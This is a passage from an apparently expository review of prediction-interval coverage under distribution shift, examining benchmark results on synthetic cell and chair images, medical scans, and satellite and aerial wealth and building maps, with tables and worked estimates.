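$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big|\,\text{coverage}(C_{\alpha_j}) - (1-\alpha_j)\,\big|$$

This catches a model whose 90% intervals happen to be right while its 50% intervals are wrong. But the absolute value doesn't show whether intervals are too short or too long, and when they are too short, low levels pull the average down, because a 10% interval can fall short by at most 10 points. On Cells-Tails, split conformal prediction achieved coverage close to 60% of the stated probability at all three levels tested. If coverage were exactly 60% of the stated probability at every level, the expected calibration error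 would be 0.20, although the 90% intervals would fall short by 36 points. Gustafsson and colleagues chose a single level because practitioners pick one value of $\alpha$ and expect the intervals to achieve the corresponding coverage.

Some measures, such as sparsification, test only whether the predictions with the largest stated uncertainty also have the largest errors. A model can score perfectly on them even if all its intervals are ten times too short. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, the length of an ensemble's 95% intervals still tracked its errors fairly well under the most severe shifts, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets, but the intervals covered only 60% of the true values.

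Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigns to the true value, averaged over the test images. Higher is better. For a Gaussian model, an error of $k$ standard deviations subtracts $k^2/2$ from an image's log-likelihood, so an error of 2 standard deviations subtracts 2 and one of 20 subtracts 200. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average.

In Yi and Bessa's ChairAngle-Gap results, a nearly uninformative model beats a much more accurate one on both likelihood and coverage. Their ensemble of Gaussian models had a root mean square error of 2.4° and a log-likelihood of −5.86. A single Gaussian network trained with a rewritten loss had an error of 26° but a better log-likelihood, −4.69. Answering "45°, give or take 26°" for every chair, without looking at the picture, would score about the same. The network's 95% intervals were also close to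 calibrated, with 97% coverage, but they averaged 89° in length on a 90° scale. Such wide intervals are arguably better than narrow ones that miss the true angle, but nobody would want to use them. Interval length is the only one of these measures of uncertainty that reveals the problem.

The Winkler score combines coverage and length in one number, and lower scores are better. It equals the length of the interval, plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the interval misses the true value. For a 90% interval the multiplier is 20, so an interval from 128 to 150 cells scores 22 if it contains the true count and 22 + 20 × 8 = 182 if the true count is 158. An overconfident method can still score well. When the engineering researchers applied a mild shift, the method with the best average rank had 95% intervals that covered only 81% of cases, but they were short enough to offset the penalties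 for the misses.

Worst-group coverage, the lowest coverage in any group of test cases, depends on a sensible choice of groups, and small groups make it noisy. With 15 cases, the smallest group the engineering researchers allowed, the standard error at 90% coverage is almost 8 percentage points, so the lowest of several such values will tend to be low by chance alone. The synthetic image datasets avoid both problems because their images divide clearly into those with values that occurred in training and those with values that did not, with thousands in each group.

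### Coverage on unseen values

Gustafsson and colleagues do not report coverage separately for the two groups, but one can estimate it from their totals. The calculation below is not theirs. Let $p$ be the share of test images whose value occurred in the training range, and let $c$ be the coverage on the rest. If the familiar images keep their 90% coverage, total coverage is

$$C = 0.9\,p + (1-p)\,c \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{C - 0.9\,p}{1-p}$$

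If test values are spread evenly over the range, $p$ is about one half for both shifted Cells datasets and two thirds for both shifted ChairAngle datasets. For split conformal prediction on Cells-Tails, $c = (0.554 - 0.45)/0.5 = 0.21$. The other estimates follow, in percent.

| Method | Cells-Tails | Cells-Gap | ChairAngle-Tails | ChairAngle-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction on absolute errors | 21 | 38 | 5 | 18 |
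| Quantile regression | 14 | 39 | 18 | 29 |
| Gaussian model | 19 | 42 | 7 | 28 |
| Ensemble of plain regressors | 10 | 45 | 4 | 45 |
| Ensemble of Gaussian models | 27 | 51 | 5 | 39 |

Total coverage on ChairAngle-Tails is 62% because the intervals achieve the promised coverage for two thirds of the chairs but almost never contain the true angle for the remaining third.

The estimates assume 90% coverage on familiar images. If that coverage were 91%, the estimates for chairs would drop by 2 points and those for cells by 1. The assumption looks reasonable, because the Gaussian model covered 89% of the Cells-Tails images left after a filter removed the unfamiliar ones.

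### Why removing values defeats calibration

In both tasks the image practically fixes its value. The validation error for chairs averages 0.3° with split conformal prediction, so there is hardly any doubt about the angle once the network has seen the picture. This blurs the line between covariate shift and label shift. Suppose that $y = g(x)$ exactly, so that each image has only one possible value. Label shift then gives

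$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(g(x))}{p_{\text{train}}(g(x))}$$

The correct value for each image stays the same, so every label shift is also a covariate shift. This is only approximately true if the image leaves some doubt about the value, for instance because one cell hides another. Not every covariate shift is a label shift, since showing new chair models at the old angles would change the images without changing the distribution of angles.

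The ratio on the left is the density ratio, which measures how much more common an image is in the test set than in the training set. On Cells-Tails, each count from 51 to 150 makes up 1% of the training images and 0.5% of the test images, so the ratio is one half for every image in that range. For counts missing from training, the ratio is infinite, which is the support mismatch described earlier. Weighting the validation images by this ratio would give them all the same weight and leave the interval width unchanged. The validation set has no images with 20 cells or close to it, so it can't be used to estimate how large the errors on such images are.

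No method that learns only from data with some values missing can guarantee finite intervals with the right coverage on those values. A method may still do well if its network happens to extend the pattern correctly, which depends on where the missing values lie.

### Gaps and tails

Every method had higher estimated coverage on values missing from the middle of the training range than on values missing from the ends. For the plain ensemble on chairs, estimated coverage was 45% in the middle and 4% at the ends. A network trained on chairs at 30° and 60° has examples on both sides of a chair at 45°, but a chair at 2° is outside the range it was trained on.

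The prediction errors fit this explanation. Suppose a crude model predicts perfectly for values seen in training and gives the nearest such value for all others. If test values are spread evenly, its root mean square error would be about 21 cells on either shifted Cells dataset and 5° on either shifted ChairAngle dataset. The ensemble of Gaussian models that Yi and Bessa trained had less than half that error on the gap datasets (7.9 cells and 2.4°), but more on the tail datasets (24.3 cells and 6.5°). The ensemble partly interpolates across the gap, but beyond the ends of the training range it either doesn't extrapolate or extrapolates wrongly.

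The crude model also helps explain why unseen chairs fare worse than unseen cell counts. Split conformal prediction gave intervals of about ±7 cells on Cells-Tails. An interval centred at the edge of the training range would cover 7 of the 50 missing counts on that side, or 14%. The chair intervals were about ±0.66°, which would cover 4% of the missing 15°. The estimates of 21% and 5% are not far from these figures. The chair model is more precise on familiar images, so its intervals are shorter and miss almost every unfamiliar chair.

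Newer methods have made more progress with gaps than with tails. Yi and Bessa propose training one network to predict the noise in the data, then holding that estimate fixed while training a group of networks to predict the value. Compared with their ordinary ensemble of Gaussian models, this raised the coverage of 95% intervals on Cells-Gap from 75% to 82%, while the average interval length grew from 17 to 26 cells. On ChairAngle-Gap, coverage rose from 75% to 80%, but the intervals became four times as long and the typical error more than doubled. On the tail datasets, coverage rose only from 56% to 59% for cells and from 64.7% to 65.1% for chairs.

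### Shifts of increasing size

To see whether coverage falls gradually or all at once, Gustafsson and colleagues built three intermediate steps between Cells and Cells-Tails, and three more between ChairAngle and ChairAngle-Gap. These keep the final dataset's training range and progressively widen the test range. Coverage dropped with each step for all five methods.

Much of this decline follows from the design. The table shows the share of test values that lie in the training range, again assuming the values are evenly spread. It also shows what the coverage would be if the intervals captured the true value for 90% of images within that range and for none outside it.

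| Test values | Share seen in training | Coverage if all unseen values were missed |
|---|---|---|
| 38 to 163 cells | 79% | 71% |
| 25 to 176 cells | 66% | 59% |
| 13 to 188 cells | 57% | 51% |
| 1 to 200 cells (Cells-Tails) | 50% | 45% |
| All angles except 33.75° to 56.25° | 89% | 80% |
| All angles except 37.5° to 52.5° | 80% | 72% |
| All angles except 41.25° to 48.75° | 73% | 65% |
| 0° to 90° (ChairAngle-Gap) | 67% | 60% |

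Average coverage can therefore fall smoothly even if the intervals fail abruptly at the edge of the training range. With each step, more images lie beyond that edge, and they lie farther beyond it. The experiment doesn't show that intervals for images within that range gradually get worse.

It also does not show what happens when some values become rare in training without disappearing. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* tests the two situations separately, though on tables of measurements rather than images. Under the mild shift, the training and test data covered the same range in different proportions, and the average coverage of 95% intervals from split conformal prediction fell from about 95% to 89%. Under the severe shift, five of the seven datasets had test cases entirely outside the training range, such as concrete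 older than any sample in the training data. Average coverage on those five, across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, was 46%. The shifts in the synthetic image datasets are of this severe kind, so their results are a poor guide to coverage at a hospital that only sees more large tumours than the training hospital did.

In both studies, coverage tended to fall more where prediction errors grew more. Across 77 combinations of method and dataset, the engineering researchers found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the growth in error and the loss of coverage. Gustafsson and colleagues saw the same tendency across their twelve datasets, with stained tissue as the clear exception. The growth in error can't serve as an early warning, because calculating it requires the true values for the new images.

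The cell and chair datasets also change only one thing. The renderer, the lighting and the simulated microscope are the same in training and testing, so these experiments provide little evidence about acquisition shift. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe a computer-controlled tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, and a camera at the other end. They trained a small network to predict the light's colour setting from the camera's images. Its predictions got worse when they changed the distribution of colours, the angle of the filters or the camera's settings. They measured only prediction error, but the device could partly fill this gap by producing real photographs for testing intervals, with one known change at a time.

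## What happens when medical images come from another hospital, country or moment of the heartbeat?

Four of the benchmark's six real datasets contain medical images. Gustafsson and colleagues created the shifts by choosing which images from public collections to hold back for testing. The test images come from another country in the skin dataset, another hospital in the tissue dataset, and another moment of the heartbeat in the heart dataset. The brain dataset has hardly any shift, because the researchers split its scans at random.

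| Dataset | Value to predict | Training and validation | Test | Images (training, validation, test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkinLesionPixels | Area of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | 6,592, 1,164, 2,259 |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | Area of cell nuclei in stained tissue | CoNSeP and Kumar collections | TNBC collection | 10,808, 2,702, 2,267 |
| VentricularVolume | Volume of the heart's left ventricle | After contraction | Before contraction | 7,460, 1,288, 1,276 |
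| BrainTumourPixels | Tumour area in an MRI slice | Random scans | Other random scans | 20,614, 6,116, 6,252 |

The next table gives the coverage of the 90% intervals on the test images, in percent.

| Method | Skin | Tissue | Heart | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction on absolute errors | 70.8 | 84.1 | 60.3 | 88.6 |
| Quantile regression | 72.0 | 68.4 | 71.1 | 87.9 |
| Gaussian model | 79.7 | 58.9 | 73.1 | 87.4 |
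| Ensemble of plain regressors | 74.2 | 81.3 | 70.7 | 87.8 |
| Ensemble of Gaussian models | 82.3 | 54.9 | 79.6 | 86.8 |

None of the twenty coverage figures reaches 90%. The ranking of the methods also changes between datasets. The ensemble of Gaussian models has the highest coverage on skin and heart images and the lowest on tissue and brain images, so a method's good results on one kind of medical image are a poor reason to choose it for another.

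### How much the errors grow

Split conformal prediction on absolute errors gives every image an interval of the same length, so its results also show how much the errors grow. For 80% of the validation images, the error is no larger than half the length of the 80% interval. Coverage on the test set is the share of test images whose errors are within that same limit. Gustafsson and colleagues evaluated the same networks at 80%, 90% and 95%, which gives three such comparisons per dataset.

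| Dataset | Error that 80%, 90% and 95% of validation images stay within | Share of test images within the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 138, 246 and 423 pixels | 55%, 71% and 82% |
| Tissue | 344, 497 and 641 pixels | 74%, 84% and 90% |
| Heart | 17, 24 and 35 ml | 46%, 60% and 78% |
| Brain | 33, 47 and 62 pixels | 82%, 89% and 92% |

Interpolating between these points suggests that 80% of the Australian skin images have errors below about 390 pixels, nearly three times the Austrian figure. The 80% threshold at least doubles for heart images and grows by about a quarter for tissue images.

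Switching from 90% to 95% intervals raises coverage by less than four percentage points on Cells-Tails, but by 11 points on skin lesions and 17 on hearts. Coverage rises more on the last two because many errors on the new images are only moderately larger than those on the old ones. But the intervals become 71% longer for skin lesions, where coverage still reaches only 82%, and 48% longer for hearts, where it reaches 78%.

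### Skin lesions from Austria to Australia

The skin images come from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifier with its own light). Three of its four parts come from Austria and the fourth from Australia. Gustafsson and colleagues used a random 85% of the Austrian images for training and the other 15% for validation, then tested on all the Australian ones.

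This is a realistic test, since a company could develop a model with European clinics and sell it overseas. But the cameras, the patients and the reasons for photographing a lesion may all differ between the two countries, so the result can't show which difference matters most.

The ensemble of Gaussian models covered 82% of the Australian lesions, compared with 71% for the fixed-length intervals, even though its intervals were slightly shorter on the validation images (472 pixels on average, against 493). The ensemble probably gave longer intervals to many of the harder Australian lesions.

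Part of the loss may come from a different mix of diagnoses. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan (2025), in *COMPASS*, built intervals for lesion area on the same collection. Their network outlines each lesion, and the area is calculated from the outline. With random splits, each of the six methods they compared produced intervals that contained the true area for about 90% of the lesions.

They then put 30% of the nevi (ordinary moles) in the calibration set and 70% in the test set. Nevi are easier than the other lesions, so the calibrated intervals were longer than necessary for the test images, and coverage rose above 90%. They did the opposite with a collection of stained bowel tissue images, putting 40% of the difficult cancer images in the calibration set and 60% in the test set, and coverage fell below 90%. Neither experiment used images from a new collection.

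Mehrtens and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they classified HAM10000 images into seven skin conditions. Their conformal method returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of an interval. Across all test images, the sets contained the right diagnosis at the target rate, but the rate was above target for nevi and below it for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma.

If the Australian images include a smaller share of nevi than the Austrian ones, coverage could fall even with identical cameras. Gustafsson and colleagues report one coverage figure per method for the whole Australian set, so the size of this effect is unknown.

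### Stained tissue from another hospital

Pathologists stain tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. In this dataset, the model sees a small square of tissue and estimates how many of its 4,096 pixels belong to nuclei. The training and validation squares come from CoNSeP, which contains bowel tissue, and Kumar, which covers several organs. The test squares come from TNBC (triple-negative breast cancer). The three collections come from institutions that preserve and stain tissue differently.

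A laboratory that buys a model from elsewhere would face this kind of change. The stain, the type of tissue and the annotators' rules may all change at once, so it isn't a clean example of covariate shift. Small differences in how people outline nuclei can matter. For a round nucleus with a radius of 12 pixels, drawing the line one pixel further out adds 17% to the area, so a square with 1,000 nuclear pixels under one group's rules would have about 1,170 under the other's.

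That 170-pixel difference is not far below the conformal network's average error of 218 pixels on the validation images. If the TNBC annotators did follow different rules, some of the apparent errors would be disagreements about what counts as a nucleus, and a model couldn't avoid them by handling the new stain better.

The fixed-length intervals did best on this dataset, with 84% coverage, followed by the plain ensemble with 81%. The single Gaussian model covered only 59%, with a spread of nine points between training runs. On the validation squares, which show familiar tissue, its intervals were longer than the fixed-length ones, averaging 1,212 pixels compared with 994, and the two kinds of network had almost the same average error. On the new tissue, either the Gaussian model's predictions became much worse or its intervals became much shorter. Gustafsson and colleagues leave the cause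 open.

A change of hospital also breaks the conformal guarantee in classification. Mehrtens and colleagues used CAMELYON17, 50 tissue slides from five clinics with tumours marked by experts, and trained networks on images from three of the clinics. On test images from those three clinics, the networks were 97.6% accurate and their prediction sets reached the target coverage, but on images from the other two clinics coverage fell short. Coverage also fell short when they kept the images from the training clinics but changed the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue.

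### Hearts before and after contraction

EchoNet-Dynamic is a public collection of 10,030 ultrasound videos of the heart. Each video comes with the volume of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, at two moments: end-systole, when the heart has finished contracting, and end-diastole, just before it contracts. Gustafsson and colleagues took one still image from each video. They trained and calibrated their models on images from end-systole, when the ventricle is smaller, and tested them on images from end-diastole.

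No hospital is likely to do this. Doctors want both volumes, because together they give the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat:

$$\text{ejection fraction} = \frac{V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}$$

A ventricle that holds 86 ml before contracting and 40 ml afterwards has an ejection fraction of 53%. Anyone with the videos also has the volumes before and after contraction and would train on both. The dataset is therefore more useful as a version of Cells-Tails with real images, in which the test values tend to be larger than the training values.

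The change resembles label shift, but pure label shift would require ventricles of equal volume to look alike at both moments. A ventricle that still holds 86 ml after contracting often belongs to an enlarged or weak heart, whereas 86 ml before contracting is ordinary. The heart muscle is also thicker after contracting. Even so, coverage was 60% to 80%, compared with 50% to 59% on Cells-Tails, probably because the two ranges of volume overlap, while Cells-Tails has test values that never occur in training.

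Even with correct coverage, intervals of this length would be of little use to a doctor. Suppose the volume after contraction is known to be 40 ml, and the fixed-length interval for the volume before contraction is 86 ± 24 ml. The ejection fraction could be anywhere from 35% to 64%, a range that includes both seriously weakened and healthy hearts. The intervals may be this long partly because the benchmark's images are tiny.

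*The segmentation ceiling* (2026) reports better results for ejection fraction when the test videos come from the same source as the training videos. Its first intervals came from Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during prediction and measures how much the output varies. They covered far fewer true values than intended. A network that learned its own variance did better. Its intervals covered 93% of the test values, close to the stated level, after a single scaling factor fitted on the validation set was applied to all the variances.

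The network also predicted more uncertainty for hearts with a low ejection fraction, which were rare in the data. That would help at a hospital with many heart-failure patients, but only a little, because the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.29.

Judge, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation for Echocardiography Clinical Metric Estimation via Contour Sampling*, tested a more realistic change. Their network marks points along the edge of the ventricle and predicts an uncertainty for each. They use these to draw many plausible outlines, calculate the ejection fraction from each outline and measure how much the results vary. In the British part of the study, they trained on 684 patients and tested on 206 patients from other sites. They also trained and tested on CAMUS, a public dataset of 500 patients imaged with one scanner model and one protocol.

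Each method's score is the average gap between its stated uncertainty and its actual error, across groups of predictions sorted by stated uncertainty. A lower score is better. The table shows the ejection fraction scores for four of the eleven versions tested.

| Method | CAMUS | British patients from other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Separate uncertainty for each pixel | 21.8 | 156.9 |
| Repeated predictions on altered copies of the image | 15.9 | 135.9 |
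| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.4 | 182.6 |
| Sampled outlines | 8.4 | 22.1 |

All eleven versions scored worse on the British patients, by factors of 2.5 to 8.5. The new sites may not be the main reason. The British scans came from several manufacturers' machines and included patients under induced stress, so they may have been harder to measure anyway, and the study had no British test set from familiar sites for comparison. The score also doesn't show whether the stated uncertainty was too small or too large. The choice of method clearly mattered, because sampled outlines did about as well on the British patients as separate pixel uncertainties did on CAMUS.

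### Brain scans

For the brain dataset, Gustafsson and colleagues split 484 MRI scans at random. They report using 80% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, which adds up to 120%. The image counts are 62.5%, 18.5% and 19.0% of the total, so the scans were probably split about 60/20/20. The split does not separate hospitals or scanners, so the dataset is nearly a control with no distribution shift.

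Coverage of 87% to 89% is slightly below the 90% target, but chance could explain much of the shortfall, which ranges from 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1 between hits in the same scan, the standard error is about one point from the test set alone and about 1.5 points when the validation set is included. All five methods fell below 90%, but they used the same scans, so this is much weaker evidence than five independent results.

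The shortfall comes mainly from the largest errors. At the 80% level, the four methods that Gustafsson and colleagues tested covered 80% to 82% of the slices, which is about right, but at the 95% level they covered only 90.5% to 92%. A few test scans with unusually difficult tumours could produce this pattern.

Brain-age models, which predict a person's age from an MRI scan, provide more evidence about new scanners. Researchers can easily check a model's errors against the person's actual age. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Brain Age Predictions via Conformal Prediction*, Samanta, Shafiei and colleagues (2026) built 90% intervals for people aged 6 to 22. Over 100 random splits, the median coverage was 91% and the root mean square error was 2.2 years. The intervals were 7.4 years wide, almost half of the age range.

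*ConRad* (2026) reports similarly good coverage for 171 measurements that software computes from outlined structures in medical images. Its five datasets involved no deliberate shift, and the paper warns that a change of scanner may require recalibration. The review *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) reports that large brain-imaging collections systematically violate exchangeability because their sites use scanners with different magnetic field strengths and manufacturer settings, and recruit different populations.

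Brain-age predictions can become much less accurate on new scanners. *Dimensional adversity, brain-age, & mental health* describes a public model developed on scans from 53,542 people aged 3 to 95. The model's mean absolute error was 2.47 years on its own test set and 3.90 years on an external dataset from different scanners. These figures don't include coverage, but if the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, intervals that cover 90% of people at the smaller error would cover roughly 70% at the larger one. The scanners may not be the only cause, because the external dataset could also contain people whose ages are harder to predict.

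*Increased Brain-Age Gap in Young Adults With Psychotic Experiences* found a smaller difference in error after a statistical adjustment had reduced the share of variance due to scanners from about 20% to 2%. The mean absolute error was 3.72 years on 263 held-out people and 4.27 years on an external dataset. By the same rough calculation, coverage would fall from 90% to about 85%. However, the confidence intervals for the two errors overlap, so the error may have increased little or not at all.

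A scanner can also shift all predictions in the same direction. Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues tested three public models in *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*. Repeated scans on the same scanner gave reliable estimates, but every model's estimates still differed between scanners. Suppose a model is as accurate as the one Samanta and colleagues built, but one hospital's scanner adds 2.2 years to every prediction. The model's 7.4-year intervals would then cover only about 75% of that hospital's patients, again assuming bell-shaped errors.

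Adjusting prediction intervals on a hospital's own patients could correct their average coverage but might not correct coverage within each age group and sex. *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples* raises this problem for the ranges used to classify brain measurements as normal or abnormal.

A hospital that wants to check coverage itself also needs enough cases. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) worked with hand X-rays that show how mature a child's bones are. They used validation images to set the thresholds for when the model declines to answer, but these transferred poorly to the test set of only 200 images, so they treated the bone-age results as illustrative. With 200 independent cases, the standard error of coverage is about two percentage points at 90%. A hospital would almost certainly notice a fall to 75%, but could easily miss a fall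 to 87%.

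## What happens when satellite and aerial models are used in a new region?

Satellites photograph the whole planet, but ground surveys cover only parts of it. Developers therefore train a model on places where wealth, building area or tree height has already been measured, then use it to map places without those measurements. A hospital can choose to use a model only on the scanner it was built for, but a mapmaker usually needs predictions for a new region.

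Satellite and aerial images look different from region to region. Roofs may be tile in one region and sheet metal in another, and houses may stand in dense blocks or lie scattered among trees. A lower sun casts longer shadows, and the same farmland is green in the wet season and brown in the dry one. The equipment also varies. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) mapped wealth across Africa with images from three Landsat satellites and two generations of night-light sensors. A Landsat satellite passes over a village about every 16 days, but clouds spoil many of the images, so the usable ones may come from different seasons in wet and dry regions.

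The 2023 benchmark has one satellite dataset and one aerial dataset. AssetWealth tests models on African countries that are absent from the training data. AerialBuildingPixels trains models on two American cities and tests them on rural Austria. The table gives the percentage coverage of the 90% intervals on the test images.

| Method | AssetWealth | AerialBuildingPixels |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction on absolute errors | 87.1 | 63.8 |
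| Quantile regression | 82.4 | 76.3 |
| Gaussian model | 84.5 | 69.9 |
| Ensemble of plain regressors | 87.3 | 77.2 |
| Ensemble of Gaussian models | 86.6 | 81.2 |

All ten coverage figures are below 90%, but the loss of coverage is much larger on the aerial images. Coverage there also varies by 2 to 9 points between evaluations of the same method, so a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

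### Wealth in countries without training data

AssetWealth comes from PovertyMap, the wealth dataset in WILDS. According to *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), PovertyMap covers 19,669 survey clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, in 23 African countries. Each image has eight channels: seven bands of light recorded by Landsat and one channel of night lights. Gustafsson and colleagues used 9,797 images for training, 1,000 from the same countries for validation and 3,963 for testing.

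The true values come from the Demographic and Health Surveys, whose interviewers ask households what they own and what their homes are like. Statisticians combine each household's answers into one number and average these numbers over each cluster. On the International Wealth Index, which Pettersson and colleagues use, a household scores 0 if it has none of the listed assets and 100 if it has all of them, including a television, a car, a flush toilet and at least three rooms. PovertyMap has its own index, built from the same surveys.

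Satellite images don't show household assets such as televisions, so a model has to rely on visible signs of wealth. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) lists urban form, infrastructure, farming and night lights. How well these signs match household assets can differ between countries. For example, water pipes are underground, so two villages that look identical from above can differ in how many homes have flush toilets, which would be concept shift. The wealth index may also change meaning. Owning a flush toilet depends on the local water mains as well as a family's means, so equal scores need not reflect equal prosperity. Koh and colleagues also warn of economic and cultural differences across borders.

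Coverage on AssetWealth falls only 3 to 8 points short of the target, and the loss of accuracy in a similar experiment is about the right size to explain this. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, the correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.868 on validation images from the network's training countries and 0.830 on images from ten other countries. The share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 75% to 69%. If wealth varies equally in both groups, the unexplained variance grew by 26% and the typical error by 12%. If the errors are also bell-shaped, 90% intervals calibrated on the first group would cover about 86% of the second. This is a rough check, because correlation is unaffected by an error that shifts every prediction by the same amount.

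The small number of test countries limits how far the result generalises. In one standard PovertyMap split, the test countries are Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Mali and Rwanda. If coverage varied between countries with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average over five countries would have a standard error of more than 2 points, no matter how many villages each country contributed. Gustafsson and colleagues do not report coverage by country, so coverage in one country may have been much worse than the average.

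The difference between urban and rural areas seems to matter more than the difference between countries. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) used PovertyMap data from 2014 to 2016 and treated urban and rural clusters as two sources. When it set 90% intervals using only one source, coverage fell to as little as about 60%. A split by country leaves both urban and rural clusters in the training and test data, which may be one reason AssetWealth is among the benchmark's milder shifts.

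Collecting more validation images from the surveyed countries would not solve the problem. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) studied rules that choose an interval width so that the miss rate stays below a target with high probability. When the test data had shifted, a rule that ignored the shift exceeded the target more often as the calibration set grew. The extra data reduced only the uncertainty about errors in the old setting, so the rule left less margin for errors in the new one.

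### Buildings from American cities to rural Austria

AerialBuildingPixels starts from 180 large aerial photographs of five places. The training and validation images come from Austin and Chicago, and the test images come from West Tyrol in Austria. Gustafsson and colleagues shrank each photograph to 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, cut it into 64 × 64 squares and removed every square without a building. The model estimates how many of a square's 4,096 pixels belong to buildings.

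Each photograph yields 225 whole squares, so if the five places contributed 36 photographs each, the two cities produced 16,200 squares and West Tyrol produced 8,100. Of these, 13,981 of the city squares (86%) and 3,890 of the Tyrolean squares (48%) contained a building and passed the filter. Moving from city to countryside therefore changes the labels as well as the appearance of the images, and the filter hides part of that change by removing squares without buildings, which are more common in West Tyrol.

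Someone mapping West Tyrol would also need predictions for squares without buildings, just as a hospital would need them for brain slices without a tumour. Coverage on the full map could be higher than in the table if the network predicts almost no buildings for meadows, or lower if it mistakes bare rock for roofs.

The fixed-length intervals extend 519 pixels, an eighth of the square's area, on each side of the prediction, yet they miss the true value for 36% of the test squares. Many of these misses are probably overestimates. The Tyrolean square that Gustafsson and colleagues print as an example has 433 building pixels, compared with 1,097 in their American example. A network would have to predict a negative area to underestimate 433 by more than 519. Letting the Gaussian model decline about a third of the squares did little to fix the problem, raising its coverage only from 70% to 77%.

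Gustafsson and colleagues then replaced West Tyrol with two other test areas, Kitsap County in Washington State and Vienna. They thought the shift might be smaller in both, because Kitsap County is in the same country as the training cities and Vienna is a large city like them. But coverage showed no clear trend.

This suggests that the intervals can't safely be trusted in a new area just because it shares a country or a type of settlement with the training area. The three shifts may still differ modestly in size, since the variation between evaluations could hide such a difference. Geographic distance is at best a proxy for the things that affect a network's errors, such as roof colour, trees that overhang houses, or the camera. A nearby valley can differ from the training area in these respects more than a distant suburb does.

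### Spatial autocorrelation

Nearby places tend to have similar values, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Villages along one road share a market and a power line, and neighbouring fields share soil and rain. If developers test a map on a random split of the data, the model can therefore do well on a test village by recognising the area around a nearby training village.

A simple calculation shows how much this can flatter a map. Suppose the correlation between the wealth of two villages $d$ kilometres apart is

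$$\rho(d) = e^{-d/10}$$

A model that ignores the image and uses only the nearest surveyed village can explain a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in wealth, so its typical error is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of wealth. If a developer sets the length of 90% intervals using validation villages 1 km from the nearest training village, keeps that length everywhere, and the errors are bell-shaped, the results would be as follows.

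| Distance to the nearest training village | Variance explained | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 82% | 90% |
| 2 km | 67% | 78% |
| 5 km | 37% | 62% |
| 10 km | 14% | 55% |
| 20 km | 2% | 52% |

The model predicts very well in the random test, but it is useless 20 km away, where its intervals miss almost half of the villages. Real networks should do better because they also learn signs of wealth that hold elsewhere, but they can use the shortcut too. Pettersson and colleagues' images are 6.72 km wide, so two images centred 2 km apart overlap by more than 60%.

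*Conformal PM2.5 Mapping Under Spatial Covariate Shift* (Adjei, Abotsi and colleagues, 2026) cites an American air-pollution study by Just and colleagues in which the typical prediction error was 48% higher under a spatial split than under a random one. By the same bell-curve calculation, 90% intervals set with the random split would cover only about 73% of cases in the spatial test.

Shuffling the surveyed places doesn't make them exchangeable with unsurveyed ones. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, warns that spatial autocorrelation violates the exchangeability assumption behind conformal intervals and that ensembles can be overconfident on spatial data.

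Researchers disagree about whether to use spatial splits to estimate a map's accuracy. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* reports that one side argued for avoiding them completely, and that several later studies used this argument to justify random splits. The argument works when survey points are scattered over the whole map, but random splits considerably overestimate accuracy when the points are clustered.

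Images of a new region often come from a new year too, which complicates the problem further. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* found that existing wealth models perform worse on images from another period. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026), a study of farmland in the United States, holds out regions and years together in one test and whole years in another. It also trains models in one ecological region and applies them in a different one. A model that accurately forecasts next year's harvest in a county it was trained on may still fail in a new region.

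### Interval coverage in recent maps

The most detailed recent test of prediction intervals for wealth, by Pettersson and colleagues, used 67,829 neighbourhoods in 38 countries. They kept neighbourhoods in different folds at least 9.5 km apart, the diagonal of one image, so that no test image overlapped a training image. The raw 90% intervals from their quantile network covered 79.5% of the test neighbourhoods. A conformal adjustment on a separate fold raised coverage to 90.0%.

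That success depends on how Pettersson and colleagues built the folds. They balanced the number of neighbourhoods from each country across the folds, so the calibration and test neighbourhoods came from the same countries in similar proportions. The 90.0% is therefore good evidence of how the intervals perform in unsurveyed neighbourhoods of surveyed countries, but not in a country without a survey. For a new region, they recommend recalibrating the intervals with a small, recent survey.

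The adjusted intervals are also long, and half span more than 28.7 points on the 100-point index. An interval of that length centred on the average neighbourhood runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and contains 40% of the neighbourhoods in the data. Households at the lower end have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the upper end have televisions and refrigerators. Only 34% of neighbourhoods had adjusted 95% intervals that fell entirely on one side of a poverty line set at 20 points. The model explains 75% of the variance in wealth, close to the top of the range of 56% to 76% in eight recent papers, so a published map without intervals may be just as uncertain.

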